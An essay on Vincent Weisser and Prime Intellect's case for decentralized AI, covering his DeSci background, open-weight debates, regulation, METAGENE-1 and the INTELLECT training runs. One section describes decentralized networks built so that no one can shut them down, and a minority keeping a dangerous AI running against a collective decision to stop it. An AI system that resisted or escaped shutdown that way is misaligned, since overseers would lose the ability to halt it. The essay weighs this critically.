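# Vincent Weisser's case for decentralized AI as a check on concentrated power

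## Who Vincent Weisser is and what Prime Intellect set out to do

Vincent Weisser is the co-founder and chief executive of Prime Intellect, a San Francisco company that rents out computing power for AI, builds software for training models on machines in many places, and trains models that anyone can download. He previously worked in decentralized science, a movement that uses cryptocurrency tools to fund and organize research outside universities and state agencies. He believes the greatest danger from advanced AI is that a few companies and governments will control it. Many people concerned about AI are mainly worried that nobody will control it, and much of the dispute over his work is about how these two fears relate.

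Researchers call an AI system aligned when it pursues the aims its developers or users intend. The older fear is misalignment, in which a system far more capable than people pursues aims that nobody gave it, and people cannot stop it. The Generalist, a newsletter and podcast that interviewed Weisser in March 2026, described his fear as what happens if advanced AI is perfectly aligned with the interests of a small group of institutions. Such an AI would serve its owners well, but everyone else may lose an old protection, because powerful people would no longer need other people to carry out their orders.

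Someone can fear both concentrated power and misaligned AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, told Luisa Rodriguez that "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans". He reasoned that if one to five companies each run a million copies of their few best models, about ten minds decide almost everything. He added that nobody currently chooses the values of those minds, because alignment is unsolved. The two problems need different remedies, since spreading AI among many owners does not make any single system more obedient, and solving alignment does not change who gives the orders. Solving alignment could even make concentrated power worse, because an obedient machine is more useful to a tyrant than an erratic one.

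### From decentralized science to AI

Weisser studied at CODE University of Applied Sciences and co-founded dex.blue, a cryptocurrency exchange, according to the speaker biography in AI Engineer's *Vincent Weisser*. He then helped start VitaDAO, which funds research into ageing. A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, pools money and lets its members vote on how to spend it, using tokens and contracts on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party runs. VitaDAO aimed to fund anti-ageing work in its very early stages, according to Endpoints News' *Pfizer-backed decentralized cooperative raises $4.1M to fund longevity research*. Pfizer's venture arm had put in $500,000. Weisser worked on VitaDAO's fellowship of fast grants and its Longevity Prize, and led AI work at Molecule, a platform for intellectual property in drug research.

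The Generalist credits Weisser with helping to unlock roughly $40 million for unconventional research. "Unlock" is vaguer than "raise" or "grant," and the sum is about ten times the round that Endpoints News reported, so it presumably includes money from well beyond VitaDAO.

In *Why DeSci?*, a talk at a conference on the Ethereum blockchain, Weisser (2023) said the problems with ordinary science were centralization, difficulty reproducing results, and poor access to funding and laboratories. VitaDAO's *Science & medicine are a monopoly* went further, arguing that decentralized funders would have to support researchers so fully that researchers no longer needed the established grant agencies. A similarly demanding standard applies in AI, where an alternative to the big laboratories must come near their scale before anyone can rely on it.

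Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, shared much of this outlook. When Weisser interviewed him for a podcast that Molecule published, Buterin said that cryptocurrency lets a wide range of individuals fund science alongside the traditional institutions. One of his examples was quadratic funding, a rule for dividing a pot of matching money that gives far more weight to the number of supporters than to their wealth. In its standard form, a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. Buterin compared two projects that each collect $20,000. The first has two donors who give $10,000 each. The square roots add up to 200, which gives a total of $40,000 and therefore a match of $20,000. The second has 20,000 donors who give a dollar each. The formula gives it a total of $400 million, so in practice it takes nearly the whole pot.

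Weisser also helped organize Zuzalu, a temporary community that brought two hundred people together in Montenegro. In *Why I Built Zuzalu*, Buterin (2023) described it as an experiment in whether online networks can become real communities. Lifespan Research Institute's *Zuzalu* records that a small group conceived the project and that Buterin started it and was its main sponsor, so Weisser was one of several organizers.

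Weisser then applied his diagnosis of science to AI with little change. After speaking to him in April 2024, Niamh Rowe of *Fortune* reported in *AI startup Prime Intellect raises $5.5M to build high-powered, decentralized research platform* (2024) that he saw academics without computing power on one side and Silicon Valley giants working behind closed doors on the other. "There's no middle ground," he said. A year later he led an Oxford session on decentralization in science and AI. The reading list in OxTalks' *Philosophy, AI, and Innovation Seminar* (2025) paired Prime Intellect's account of its first large training run with "The Republic of Science", an essay in which Michael Polanyi argued that science advances when independent researchers adjust to one another's results, and that central direction would cripple it. The pairing suggests a parallel, but training an advanced model requires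 a great many very expensive chips, while Polanyi's scientists needed mainly freedom and a modest laboratory.

### The writers he cites

Weisser named most of his influences in an early 2025 interview with Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *Distributed Training, Decentralized AI*. He takes his forecast of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, from Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He said he had followed such predictions for about fifteen years and found that they had held up surprisingly well, and he expected superintelligence probably within a decade. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is also the best-known statement of the fear of misalignment, but Weisser accepts its forecast much more readily than that fear. A later book by Bostrom, on life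 in a world where machines have solved the practical problems, gave him a picture of people spending their time raising children, making art and trying to understand things.

On policy, Weisser cites the physicist David Deutsch for the view that regulating computing power resembles regulating code or mathematics, and for the more general idea that the only way past a hard problem is to solve it, which AI can help people do. He takes from Buterin the idea of defensive acceleration, or d/acc, a proposal to speed up technologies that favour defence, democracy and decentralization. Weisser, who had started both Prime Intellect and VitaDAO, gave a ten-minute talk called *A d/acc vision for decentralized ai* at Devcon in Bangkok in November 2024. Buterin's idea is the most important of the four for what follows because it lets Weisser present the spread of powerful technology as itself a safety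 measure.

The company's name comes from Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, in which a single all-powerful computer remakes the world for humanity's benefit and some people hate the result.

### Why training has needed one big building

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training begins with random values and corrects them over many thousands of small steps. At each step, many chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), process different portions of text, and each computes how the weights should change. The chips then combine their corrections so they all begin the next step with the same model.

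The pooling ties the chips to one place. For a model of 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one full correction comes to 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits. A link of 400 gigabits a second, of the kind data centres use between machines, can carry that in 0.4 seconds. A one-gigabit internet connection takes two minutes and forty seconds at every step, while costly chips stand idle. Bigger models also do not fit in the memory of one chip, so engineers split them into pieces that have to exchange results in the middle of each step.

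For this reason the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, have put their chips into enormous clusters, and anyone who cannot pay for a cluster has had to do without one. By 2024 Weisser thought that training was moving away from single sites. When Rowe asked him why the moment was right, he pointed to Gemini, which Google had trained across more than one cluster. "There's not enough compute [computing power] in one place," he told her. His co-founder, Johannes Hagemann, told The Cognitive Revolution that a shortage of electricity would force even the largest projects to spread over several sites, though the big companies could connect theirs with cables of 40 to 100 gigabits a second, which Prime Intellect did not have.

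Gemini is an awkward example to use in arguing for decentralized AI, however, because Google controlled the whole run. Distributed training means training one model on machines at several sites joined by ordinary network links, and a single company can use it simply to grow. In decentralized AI, many parties share in the training, ownership and control. Distributed training can help bring that about, but someone still has to arrange the shared ownership.

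A similar caution applies to open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights of such a model, run it and modify it, but the data and code that produced it may stay secret. Someone who has the weights but no computing cluster can use and adjust the model, but depends on its maker for the next one. Weisser accepts this, and AI Engineer reports his view that access to weights means little if a handful of companies still control the infrastructure for improving them.

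### The plan of April 2024

Weisser founded Prime Intellect with Hagemann, who had built software for distributed training at Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Prime Intellect, dates the founding to 2023. Prime Intellect (2024) set out a four-part "Masterplan" in a launch post of 22 April 2024, which both founders signed.

The first was a worldwide market for compute, which already existed in a test version. Weisser later recalled that a start-up needing a thousand GPUs had to sign a two-year contract, at a time when hundreds of cloud companies and thousands of data centres had some kind of capacity. Prime Intellect would own few chips itself, but would gather these offers in one place and let customers rent on demand. He told Rowe it would be "like finding a flight or hotel", with reviews of each supplier's speed and reliability.

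The second part was software for distributed training across clusters with different hardware, so that scattered rented machines could work as one. The founders said it was in development and admitted that significant challenges remained.

The post's third item was models for language, agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), code and science. The scientific aims included drug discovery for longevity and the design of new materials. The founders wanted people to build language models the way programmers build open-source software, with each group improving what another had released, so that nobody's training compute was wasted.

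The fourth part was a protocol for collective ownership, a set of rules recorded on a blockchain. It would give a stake in the models to people who contributed compute, code or capital, and let them govern the models together. Programmable licences would bring in money. The founders' final goal was "aligned AGI that benefits all of humanity". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do.

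Only this last part deals directly with power. A company could complete the other three and end up as one more large owner of AI, with cheaper chips and better software than its rivals. Weisser told The Cognitive Revolution that Prime Intellect is a Delaware C corporation, the usual legal form for an American start-up with shareholders, but he compared the intended set-up to Ethereum, with a foundation that gives out grants and a system that anyone may copy and improve. In the 2024 post, the founders were still "exploring" frameworks for governance. That choice matters because if votes follow contributions of compute and capital, the people with the most chips and money will have the most say. Such a rule would not give weight to the number of people, as quadratic funding does.

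The plan came with $5.5 million in seed funding, the first substantial investment in a start-up. Distributed Global and CoinFund, two investment firms that specialize in blockchain technology, led the round. The smaller backers included Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and many people from cryptocurrency companies. In a press release of 23 April, Prime Intellect (2024) quoted a CoinFund partner who looked forward to "tokenized ownership", so at least one lead investor had the fourth part of the plan in mind from the beginning.

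The founders wrote in the launch post that the power to shape AI "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few" but should be open to anyone with the ability to contribute, which is a narrower group than everyone AI will affect. The announcements that week mostly present concentration as an obstacle to progress. The press release cites prohibitive costs, inflexible contracts and proprietary models as problems, and Weisser calls decentralized AI "one of the highest impact opportunities in history". This is the old complaint about science funding, applied to AI. Weisser argued at length only in later interviews that concentrated AI endangers people's freedom, and that this danger is worse than misalignment.

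### The sources for his views

Weisser has made most of his case in interviews. The fullest statement is his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, but its machine-generated transcript contains many errors. Kurzweil's title appears as "the similarities near", the first name of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as "DiLoCo" (a method of distributed training), and Prime Intellect's slogan about making intelligence "too cheap to meter" as "achieve the media". The transcript's exact wording is therefore unreliable, although the general argument is clear. The Index, another podcast, covered the same ground in May 2025, with more on the rewards for contributors. In The Generalist's March 2026 episode, Weisser argued that many superintelligences would be safer than one.

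He also has money at stake. In July 2026 Prime Intellect raised $130 million from investors that included the venture arms of NVIDIA, Intel and Dell. Silicon Valley Daily's *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect* (2026) gives the company's own figure of more than $100 million in annualized revenue. The financing valued the business at $1 billion, according to Palazzolo in *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference*. Weisser sells what people would need if they came to agree with him, and NVIDIA and Intel make the chips. His reasons may still be good, but his forecasts about decentralized AI and his company's reports of its own success need support from people who do not stand to gain.

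## The argument as Weisser stated it in early 2025

Weisser did not lay his argument out in steps. He and Hagemann talked with Labenz for more than two hours on The Cognitive Revolution, in an episode of 5 February 2025, and the parts of the case turn up between exchanges about chip prices and bandwidth. Put in order, they come to this:

1. Superintelligence will probably arrive within about a decade.
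2. Unless someone builds an alternative, a few states and large companies will hold it.
3. People who have no such system cannot defend themselves against those who have one.
4. Therefore, superintelligence should be open and widely held.

Weisser qualified the first premise. He expected superhuman coding and mathematics early, but he thought other fields would take longer because, like self-driving, they require high reliability. A car that is 95 percent robust is useless, and nobody would trust their savings to an investing agent that loses everything one time in a hundred. He also expected curing all diseases to take longer than automating software, because biology is harder to simulate.

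He called the second premise "the default outcome". Most of his evidence came from the chip market, where the largest buyers had paid extra for scarce NVIDIA chips and got them first. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026), another advocate of open AI, adds that the incentives of a few organizations push the field toward concentration even though nobody designed it that way, and that "good intentions are not a governance system". But Weisser also told Labenz that R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had just eliminated the closed companies' lead. If he was right, the default outcome was already less bleak than his premise implies.

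The third premise depends on what it means to "have" a superintelligence. Someone who rents one from a company loses it when the company closes the account. Open weights solve that problem by letting people download the model, but they still need chips to run it, and a government with a hundred thousand chips can run far more copies than a household with one.

Even if all three premises are true, the argument needs a fourth, that opening superintelligence to everyone will prevent more harm than it causes through misuse. Weisser supported this by saying that most people use cars and the internet lawfully, and that only a tiny minority would misuse AGI. But a tiny minority would be enough if one attacker could do damage that a million defenders could not undo. His answer to this problem is defensive acceleration, an idea he took from Buterin, which is supposed to ensure that defenders have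 the better tools.

### Losing a say and losing an income

Weisser conflated two dangers. One is that most people lose their political say. The other is that they give their freedom away, which he thought they might do by putting their lives on autopilot or by handing too much to the state out of fear. He thought a single world government set up to prevent an AI catastrophe would probably be a bigger risk than the catastrophe. That is a fair warning about an extreme proposal, but there are milder ones, such as the international agreement that Malo Bourgon, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026).

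He also said that big labs had "co-opted" many of the people who had been fighting for alignment, safety and policy. He said he knew worrying stories about almost all of the labs, but he didn't share any of the stories, so nobody can check the charge. The charge is certainly not true of Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and warned Rodriguez about concentrated power as well as misaligned AI. If a lab pays a researcher, that is a reason to check the researcher's arguments, but they may still be sound.

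Weisser's economic worry was that people would own no share of the systems that produce most of the value. He expected governments to fund some kind of basic income from the windfall, but he thought inflation would erode it, so he wanted people to own part of a superintelligent system directly. The Index's *Building & Training Open AI Intelligence* (2025) describes his aim similarly, as superintelligence that is a public good and rewards its contributors through cryptocurrency.

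Despite this danger, his picture of daily life is cheerful. Most people would live as billionaires do now, free to stop working but mostly choosing not to. There would be billions of start-ups, and parents would still pay a human to look after their children. Labenz asked what purpose the billionaires would have if an AI could judge their charitable grants better than they could. Weisser replied that good founders already hire people more capable than themselves, and that anyone who really cares about malaria should be glad to hand the work over. This reply addresses meaning but does not explain how people without capital would earn a living, which is the economic worry.

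One of the two dangers can also exist without the other. A government could pay every citizen generously and let none of them influence what its AI does. Millions of people could each own a small share of a system and have as little say in it as a small shareholder has in Google.

Weisser's favourite precedent is the internet. He said "we lost" it to platform monopolies, and he did not want to lose superintelligence the same way. Elsewhere in the interview, he uses the internet as an example of openness working well, because so many of its building blocks are open. Both descriptions are accurate, since a handful of companies captured a network whose protocols anyone could use. Open components did not prevent that concentration, so open weights may not prevent it in AI.

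### Why he rejects "p(doom)"

Labenz asked Weisser whether he kept a "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. Weisser thought the habit was dangerous. People had told him their estimate was 20 percent but, when he asked why, could only say that somebody else had given that figure. He said that something may well end humanity in the billions of years ahead, but nobody can know what, when, or in what order events will come. He blamed utilitarian philosophy for encouraging confidence about such futures and thought it led to bad laws.

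Weisser is right that an estimate borrowed from someone else is worth very little, but he relies on rough estimates of his own. In the same answer he said that the odds favour good outcomes over shorter periods, and he had earlier put a high probability on the lab leaders' forecasts. His claim that concentration is "the biggest risk" also depends on comparing likelihoods.

Labenz gave his own range as 5 to 95 percent, or sometimes 10 to 90, meaning that no argument had settled the matter for him. He then asked whether it was a mistake to worry that AI could get out of control. Weisser answered that the industrial revolution and the internet had also caused havoc, and that the benefits had far outweighed it. Neither involved machines that could pursue their own aims against their makers, so the comparison does not cover the case Labenz asked about.

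### Whether open models are easier to trust

Weisser wanted people to be able to examine any system that will run their healthcare or teach their children. The closed labs offer only an API, through which customers send requests and get answers. With an open model, outsiders can look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training, and can publish fixes. He compared this to blockchains, where anyone may read the code and try to break it, and where the code that survives is very safe. He believed the world would be much safer if all frontier models were completely open source.

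Labenz doubted that "open source" was the right term. A programmer can read source code and see what each line does, but no one can read a model's weights, which are only numbers, and see how it will treat a dangerous request. Labenz, who had a small investment in the interpretability company Goodfire, agreed that having the weights helps researchers, but having them did not let anyone certify that Meta's open-weight model Llama would never do bad things.

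Later work on one of Prime Intellect's own models supports both men's arguments. In *Sparse Autoencoder Interpretability of the METAGENE-1 Genomic Foundation Model*, Jain, Jackson and colleagues looked inside the model for features that track whether a DNA sequence comes from a pathogen. They could do this only because the weights were public. They also wrote that the internal representations of such models "remain difficult to interpret".

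Weisser's best reply came later in the conversation, when he said that R1 showed users the reasoning it wrote out before answering, while OpenAI hid the equivalent text in its o1 and o3 models. He then conceded that R1's reasoning sometimes switches into Chinese or includes fragments that nobody can follow, and that it need not resemble a person's. The transparency claim therefore holds only in part, because open weights allow much better research than an API does but do not allow verification, at least not yet.

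The comparison with blockchains has another weakness. Public testing hardens a system against outside attackers, and the people who run it want the fixes. But fixes don't protect against the person running a model, who can keep the old version or remove the safeguard.

Weisser concluded that closed models should face stricter rules than open ones, and that closed labs should let a group of examiners study their code and run tests well beyond what an API permits. Stricter rules for closed models make sense for inspection, since the public can already inspect open models but not closed ones. They make less sense for release decisions, because a company can withdraw or repair a closed model the day it finds a problem, which is a reason to take more care before opening one.

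### The laws he objected to

Weisser complained that conscientious developers obey AI regulation, bad actors ignore it, and the work moves elsewhere, as Bitcoin mining did when China banned it. He dismissed compute governance, which means regulating AI through its chips and data centres, on the same grounds. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) partly supports him, writing in his newsletter *Import AI 409* that a successful run of INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect's 32-billion-parameter model, would change how many players could take part in the race to AGI.

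Weisser criticized the European Union's AI Act most harshly, calling it one of the worst ideas in Europe's history of regulation. In his view, it improved nothing, hurt small companies and helped kill a European AI community that had barely existed. He and Hagemann had both left Europe. He said powerful policy people and funders now regretted their part in such laws, but he didn't name any of them.

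The timing does not fit the charge very well. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its first prohibitions took effect three days before the episode came out. The duties for makers of general-purpose models were still six months away. The cost of complying with those duties therefore had not driven founders out of Europe by then, though fear of them may have played a part. Europe also had Mistral, a Paris company with widely used open-weight models.

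Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have made developers of the largest models write and follow safety plans. Labenz thought one draft gave a small appointed panel too much power, but he came to see the final version as light regulation. Weisser said that even the bill's supporters thought they should have pursued it at the federal level.

California and the European Union now both regulate frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. In the European Union, makers of general-purpose models have had to document their models and publish a summary of the training data since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. The Commission has proposed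 delaying the separate rules for high-risk uses of AI.

For smaller models, the EU AI Act already gives open developers some of the leniency Weisser wants. Developers who release a model under a free licence are exempt from some of the paperwork, unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Above that threshold, open and closed developers have the same duty to test for and reduce serious risks, although this is where Weisser most wants the rules to treat them differently.

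His complaint about bad actors is weakest against laws of this kind. They apply mainly to the few rich, visible companies whose power he fears, and those companies cannot easily escape abroad. His demand that closed labs admit examiners would also need a law, one more intrusive than SB 53.

### Models that nobody can take back

Labenz's other two objections concern what happens after a developer releases weights. Thousands of people may then hold copies that no one can recall, and they may later learn to do things with those copies that the developer never foresaw.

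Labenz again used R1 as his example. DeepSeek had used R1's worked solutions to train midsize open models that other companies had released earlier, including Llama, and the models' reasoning improved dramatically. Labenz suspected that their original developers, if asked, would have greatly underestimated how good the models could become. No harm came of it, which he thought was because models were still weak. He thought a stronger model might seem safe on release and become dangerous after the next discovery about how to train models.

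A developer therefore cannot settle the matter by testing before release, because the test covers only the model as it is at the time. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson raise the same general concern about biological models that anyone can download and modify.

Labenz looked for a compromise. Some large models consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of text. If one expert held all the model's knowledge of virology, a developer could leave it out of the public version. Hagemann thought this was possible but was not optimistic. The experts in existing models do not correspond to recognizable subjects, and forcing them to do so would probably make the model worse.

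Weisser never directly answered the point about recall, because Labenz moved the conversation on to METAGENE-1, which he considered one of the best examples of an open project that favours defence. Weisser's closest answer was that developers should build in small steps, test, scale up and only then give everyone access. This lowers the chance of a bad release but does not resolve either objection.

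### METAGENE-1 as an example of d/acc

METAGENE-1 is a model of DNA and RNA sequences for spotting pandemics early. Prime Intellect built it with the University of Southern California and the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a group that monitors sewage for new pathogens. Liu, Jaghouar and colleagues (2025) report in *METAGENE-1* that the observatory and its partners collected wastewater for six months, mainly in cities in California and Missouri, and sequenced more than 1.5 trillion base pairs, the letters of the genetic code. A standard program matched 55 percent of the fragments to bacteria and 2 percent to viruses, and could not identify 41 percent.

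The model has 7 billion parameters and learns to predict the next piece of a sequence, as a language model predicts the next word. It predicts sequences from ordinary sewage well, so a large error is a sign of something unusual. In *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, Grimm describes how a health agency might use such a tool to scan billions of fragments a day from aircraft wastewater and pick out a few hundred for closer study.

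Liu and colleagues tried this with 5,000 fragments each of wastewater, human DNA, mouse DNA and random letters. The average error was 1.24 for wastewater and above 5 for each of the others, so a cut-off of 3 separated wastewater from the rest well. But telling sewage from mouse DNA is much easier than finding a few traces of a new virus in sewage. On four tests with human pathogens, the model averaged 93 on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance, and the best rival scored 88. Those pathogen fragments all matched viruses already in public databases, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model would detect unknown ones.

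The safety argument rests on the model's narrow capabilities. It can handle 512 tokens at a time, or roughly 2,300 base pairs at an average of about 4.6 per token, while the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 has about 30,000. The training fragments are even shorter, mostly 100 to 300 base pairs, and users cannot give the model instructions in words. Labenz told his listeners that the model was "architecturally incapable" of generating new pathogens. Liu and colleagues wrote more cautiously that these choices limit its use for design and that the current version poses minimal risk. Even that much restraint is uncommon, as Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* finds safeguards in only 1.4 percent of biological models that are not general language models.

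METAGENE-1 was also cheap to train. Weisser seems to have said that it took twenty or thirty thousand dollars of computing power, though the transcript has "$2,030,000". The lower figure fits the size of the run, which took about 11,000 H100 chip-hours, or some $22,000 at two dollars an hour. At that price, the model is a good advertisement for d/acc, and Weisser argues persuasively that many other useful scientific models remain unbuilt. He was wrong, though, to say that COVID-19 was first detected in wastewater, since doctors in Wuhan had already noticed it in their patients.

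Detection has since depended on more than models. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation gave the observatory, now part of the nonprofit SecureBio, $17.2 million to cut the time from sample to result from fourteen days to three. In *Building a three day early warning*, SecureBio expects most of the gain to come from better transport, laboratory automation and data handling. It also wants defences that "don't depend on any single company's safeguards", which is very close to Weisser's view.

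METAGENE-1 is safe to release because it can do so little, which seriously limits its value as support for opening superintelligence, which by definition can do nearly everything. Labenz pointed out that a general-purpose AI scientist might not share METAGENE-1's safe design, and asked what other projects would. Weisser suggested a model of the living cell and an autonomous scientist under human supervision, but neither is narrow in the same way.

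Liu and colleagues, who include Hagemann, called for rigorous assessment of larger models in deciding whether to release them at all. Prime Intellect's *METAGENE-1* (2025) likewise calls for safety tests before anyone opens more capable genomic models. Weisser's own company therefore accepts Labenz's objection for genomic models. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center supports a point on each side, noting that open models sit outside the safety systems that companies run, but also that the governance of frontier AI depends too much on the companies' voluntary restraint.

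### Networks that their founders cannot stop

Near the end of the interview, Labenz asked how Prime Intellect would govern what it was building. Weisser said the company would be only one of many contributors, and he again pointed to Ethereum, which Buterin could not shut down even if he wanted to. Weisser admires this "by design" feature because it protects users from the founder as well as from governments, so that nobody can threaten to shut the network down.

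People who want to be able to halt a dangerous AI see a decentralized network's resistance to shutdown as the problem. Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute published a statement against building superintelligence under present conditions, argued for a ban in *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball*, a debate published by Liron Shapira. A ban works only if governments can find whoever is running a system and make them stop. A network that can survive a tyrant's shutdown order can also survive a justified one, because its machines cannot distinguish between the two.

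Ethereum's history suggests how far agreement among users can substitute for an off switch. In 2016 a thief drained tens of millions of dollars from an investment fund on the network, and most users agreed to alter the ledger and return the money. So a decentralized network can correct a disaster when enough people want to. But some users refused and kept the unaltered version going as Ethereum Classic, which still runs today. A rival ledger does little harm, but a minority that kept a dangerous AI running could defeat the purpose of everyone else's decision to stop.

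## What the training runs and the company's growth showed, 2024 to 2026

A network that no one can switch off matters only if it can train a useful model. When Weisser spoke to Labenz, Prime Intellect had trained one large language model over the internet. It finished two more models in 2025, INTELLECT-2 and INTELLECT-3. Outside contributors' machines did most of the computing for INTELLECT-2, but the company trained INTELLECT-3, by far the strongest of the three, on a single cluster.

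### How scattered machines can train one model

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, gets round slow connections by having the chips combine their corrections far less often than at every step. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in 2023. One round goes like this:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
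2. Each site trains its copy alone for a set number of steps, up to about 500.
3. Each site works out the difference between the weights it began with and the weights it has now.
4. The sites send one another these differences and average them.
5. An "outer optimizer", a second update rule on top of the one each site uses for its own steps, applies the average to the weights from the start of the round. It has momentum, meaning that it keeps moving partly in the direction of earlier rounds.
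6. Every site takes the merged model and begins again.

Suppose a model has 10 billion parameters, a training step takes 40 seconds, and the sites send each difference as a 4-byte number. One full set is 40 gigabytes, which takes 320 seconds to send at one gigabit per second. If the sites synchronize after every step, they compute for 40 seconds out of every 360, or 11 percent of the time. If they synchronize after every 100 steps, they compute for 4,000 seconds out of every 4,320, or about 93 percent. Rounding each number to a single byte shortens the transfer to 80 seconds and raises the share to 98 percent.

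But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so their average is a little worse than a model trained in one place, and the gap grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training compute, and that 10,000 sites might need six times as much compute as a central run. In plain DiLoCo each site must also hold the entire model, which rules out most home computers once the model is large.

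### INTELLECT-1: a small model from three continents

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 from scratch in 42 days, ending on 22 November 2024. The model has 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens (pieces of text), as Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues report in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024). Thirty companies and individuals lent the machines, in up to eight data centres across North America, Europe and Asia. The run used 112 NVIDIA H100 chips at its peak.

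The sites synchronized every 100 steps, after about 38 minutes of computing, and sent one-byte numbers. The typical exchange took 103 seconds when every site was in the United States and 469 seconds when sites were on all three continents, which reduced the share of time the chips spent computing from 96 to 83 percent. Machines joined and left without disrupting the run, except once, when four of twelve dropped out together and the team went back to a saved copy.

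The finished model was weak for its time. It scored 37.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing would score 25. The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's first LLaMA model, released in early 2023 and trained on the same amount of text, scored 35.1. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, trained on twice as much text, scored 54.8.

INTELLECT-1 seems to have been limited more by its total computing power than by the distance between its chips. Epoch AI rates it about level with a small Qwen model trained with similar compute at around the same time. The technical premise therefore held at this scale, since chips on three continents produced roughly the model one would expect from that much compute. The project was less open to ordinary people than the word "community" suggests, because its machines were servers with eight H100s each.

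### INTELLECT-2: outside labour, central control

INTELLECT-2 used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, software marks the answers, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. This suits scattered machines better than training from scratch does, because generating the attempts takes most of the computing. The machines doing it do not need to communicate with one another, and they can use slightly old weights. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports that in preliminary tests on a small model, performance did not drop when the weights were up to four steps out of date.

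For two weeks, outside contributors generated attempts at mathematics and programming problems, and a trusted cluster made every change to the weights. The contributors used about four and a half times as much compute as the cluster. Sending them each new 62-gigabyte set of weights took 14 minutes on average. Because anyone could join, each submission included a compact record of the model's internal calculations, and validators recomputed samples to catch anyone who had used a model that needed less compute or cut an answer short.

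The company started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model by Alibaba's Qwen team, and improved it very little. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 76.6 to 78.8, and its score on the 2025 contest rose from 64.8 to 64.9. It got slightly worse at following instructions and did not learn to reason at a requested length. Jaghouar and colleagues attributed the small gains to the extensive reinforcement learning Alibaba had already done. So the run was a good test of the training system, but nearly all of the model's ability came from Alibaba.

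Control of the run was also much less decentralized than the labour. Prime Intellect picked the problems and the scoring, and its trusted cluster determined how the model changed. The software that assigned work was centralized too, which the report calls a limitation and says will be replaced. Contributors had no way to change the run's direction, though they could leave if they disliked it.

### INTELLECT-3: one cluster

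The company trained INTELLECT-3 on a single cluster rather than on scattered machines as before. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025), which lists Weisser as an author, describes two months of work on 512 H200 chips with links of 400 gigabits a second. Epoch AI also describes the run as centralized.

Prime Intellect again started from another company's model, building INTELLECT-3 on GLM-4.5-Air-Base from the Chinese company Z.ai. The base model has 106 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them for each token. Prime Intellect first trained it on worked examples, many of them generated by DeepSeek's R1, and then applied reinforcement learning. Z.ai had also built a finished model from the same base, so comparing the two is unusually fair. INTELLECT-3 scored higher than Z.ai's model on all six tests that Senghaas and colleagues ran, including the 2025 AIME (88.0 to 82.0)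 and LiveCodeBench, a programming test (69.3 to 61.5). Its lead on graduate-level science questions was only 74.4 to 73.3. Z.ai's newer and larger GLM-4.6 scored higher than INTELLECT-3 on all three of these tests.

This is the best evidence in the company's record that a small organization can do serious work on strong models. Two months on 512 chips is about 740,000 chip-hours, which would cost some $1.5 million at an illustrative $2 per chip-hour. Many companies and universities could afford that. The result supports the case for open-weight models and rented clusters, but not for distributed training. Epoch AI expects frontier labs to avoid training over the internet because they can afford more efficient data centres, and the same reasoning seems to have applied to Prime Intellect as soon as it could get 512 good chips in one place.

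The software could still be used across many sites again, because it lets the machines that generate attempts sit in several clusters. Epoch AI thinks the run prepares the way for larger decentralized ones. But according to PYMNTS's *Prime Intellect Raises $130 Million to Help Companies Train AI Agents*, the company raised the money in July 2026 for larger clusters, larger reinforcement-learning runs and infrastructure for agents. The listed uses do not include another run on contributors' machines.

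### How far distributed training is from the frontier

Researchers compare training runs by total arithmetic operations, which is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By that formula, INTELLECT-1 took 6 × 10²² operations. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs over the internet had taken between one and ten times that number, and that the biggest frontier models, such as xAI's Grok 4, had taken about a thousand times more than those runs.

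The distributed runs had been growing about twentyfold a year, against fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates continued, the gap would close in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts they will, because the projects would have to find the chips. At its peak, Folding@home, a network of volunteers' computers that simulated proteins, could have trained a GPT-4-scale model in a hundred days. Bitcoin miners own equipment worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for a data centre big enough for a frontier run. From these two precedents, Epoch AI concluded that distributed networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, but probably would not catch up with the frontier this decade.

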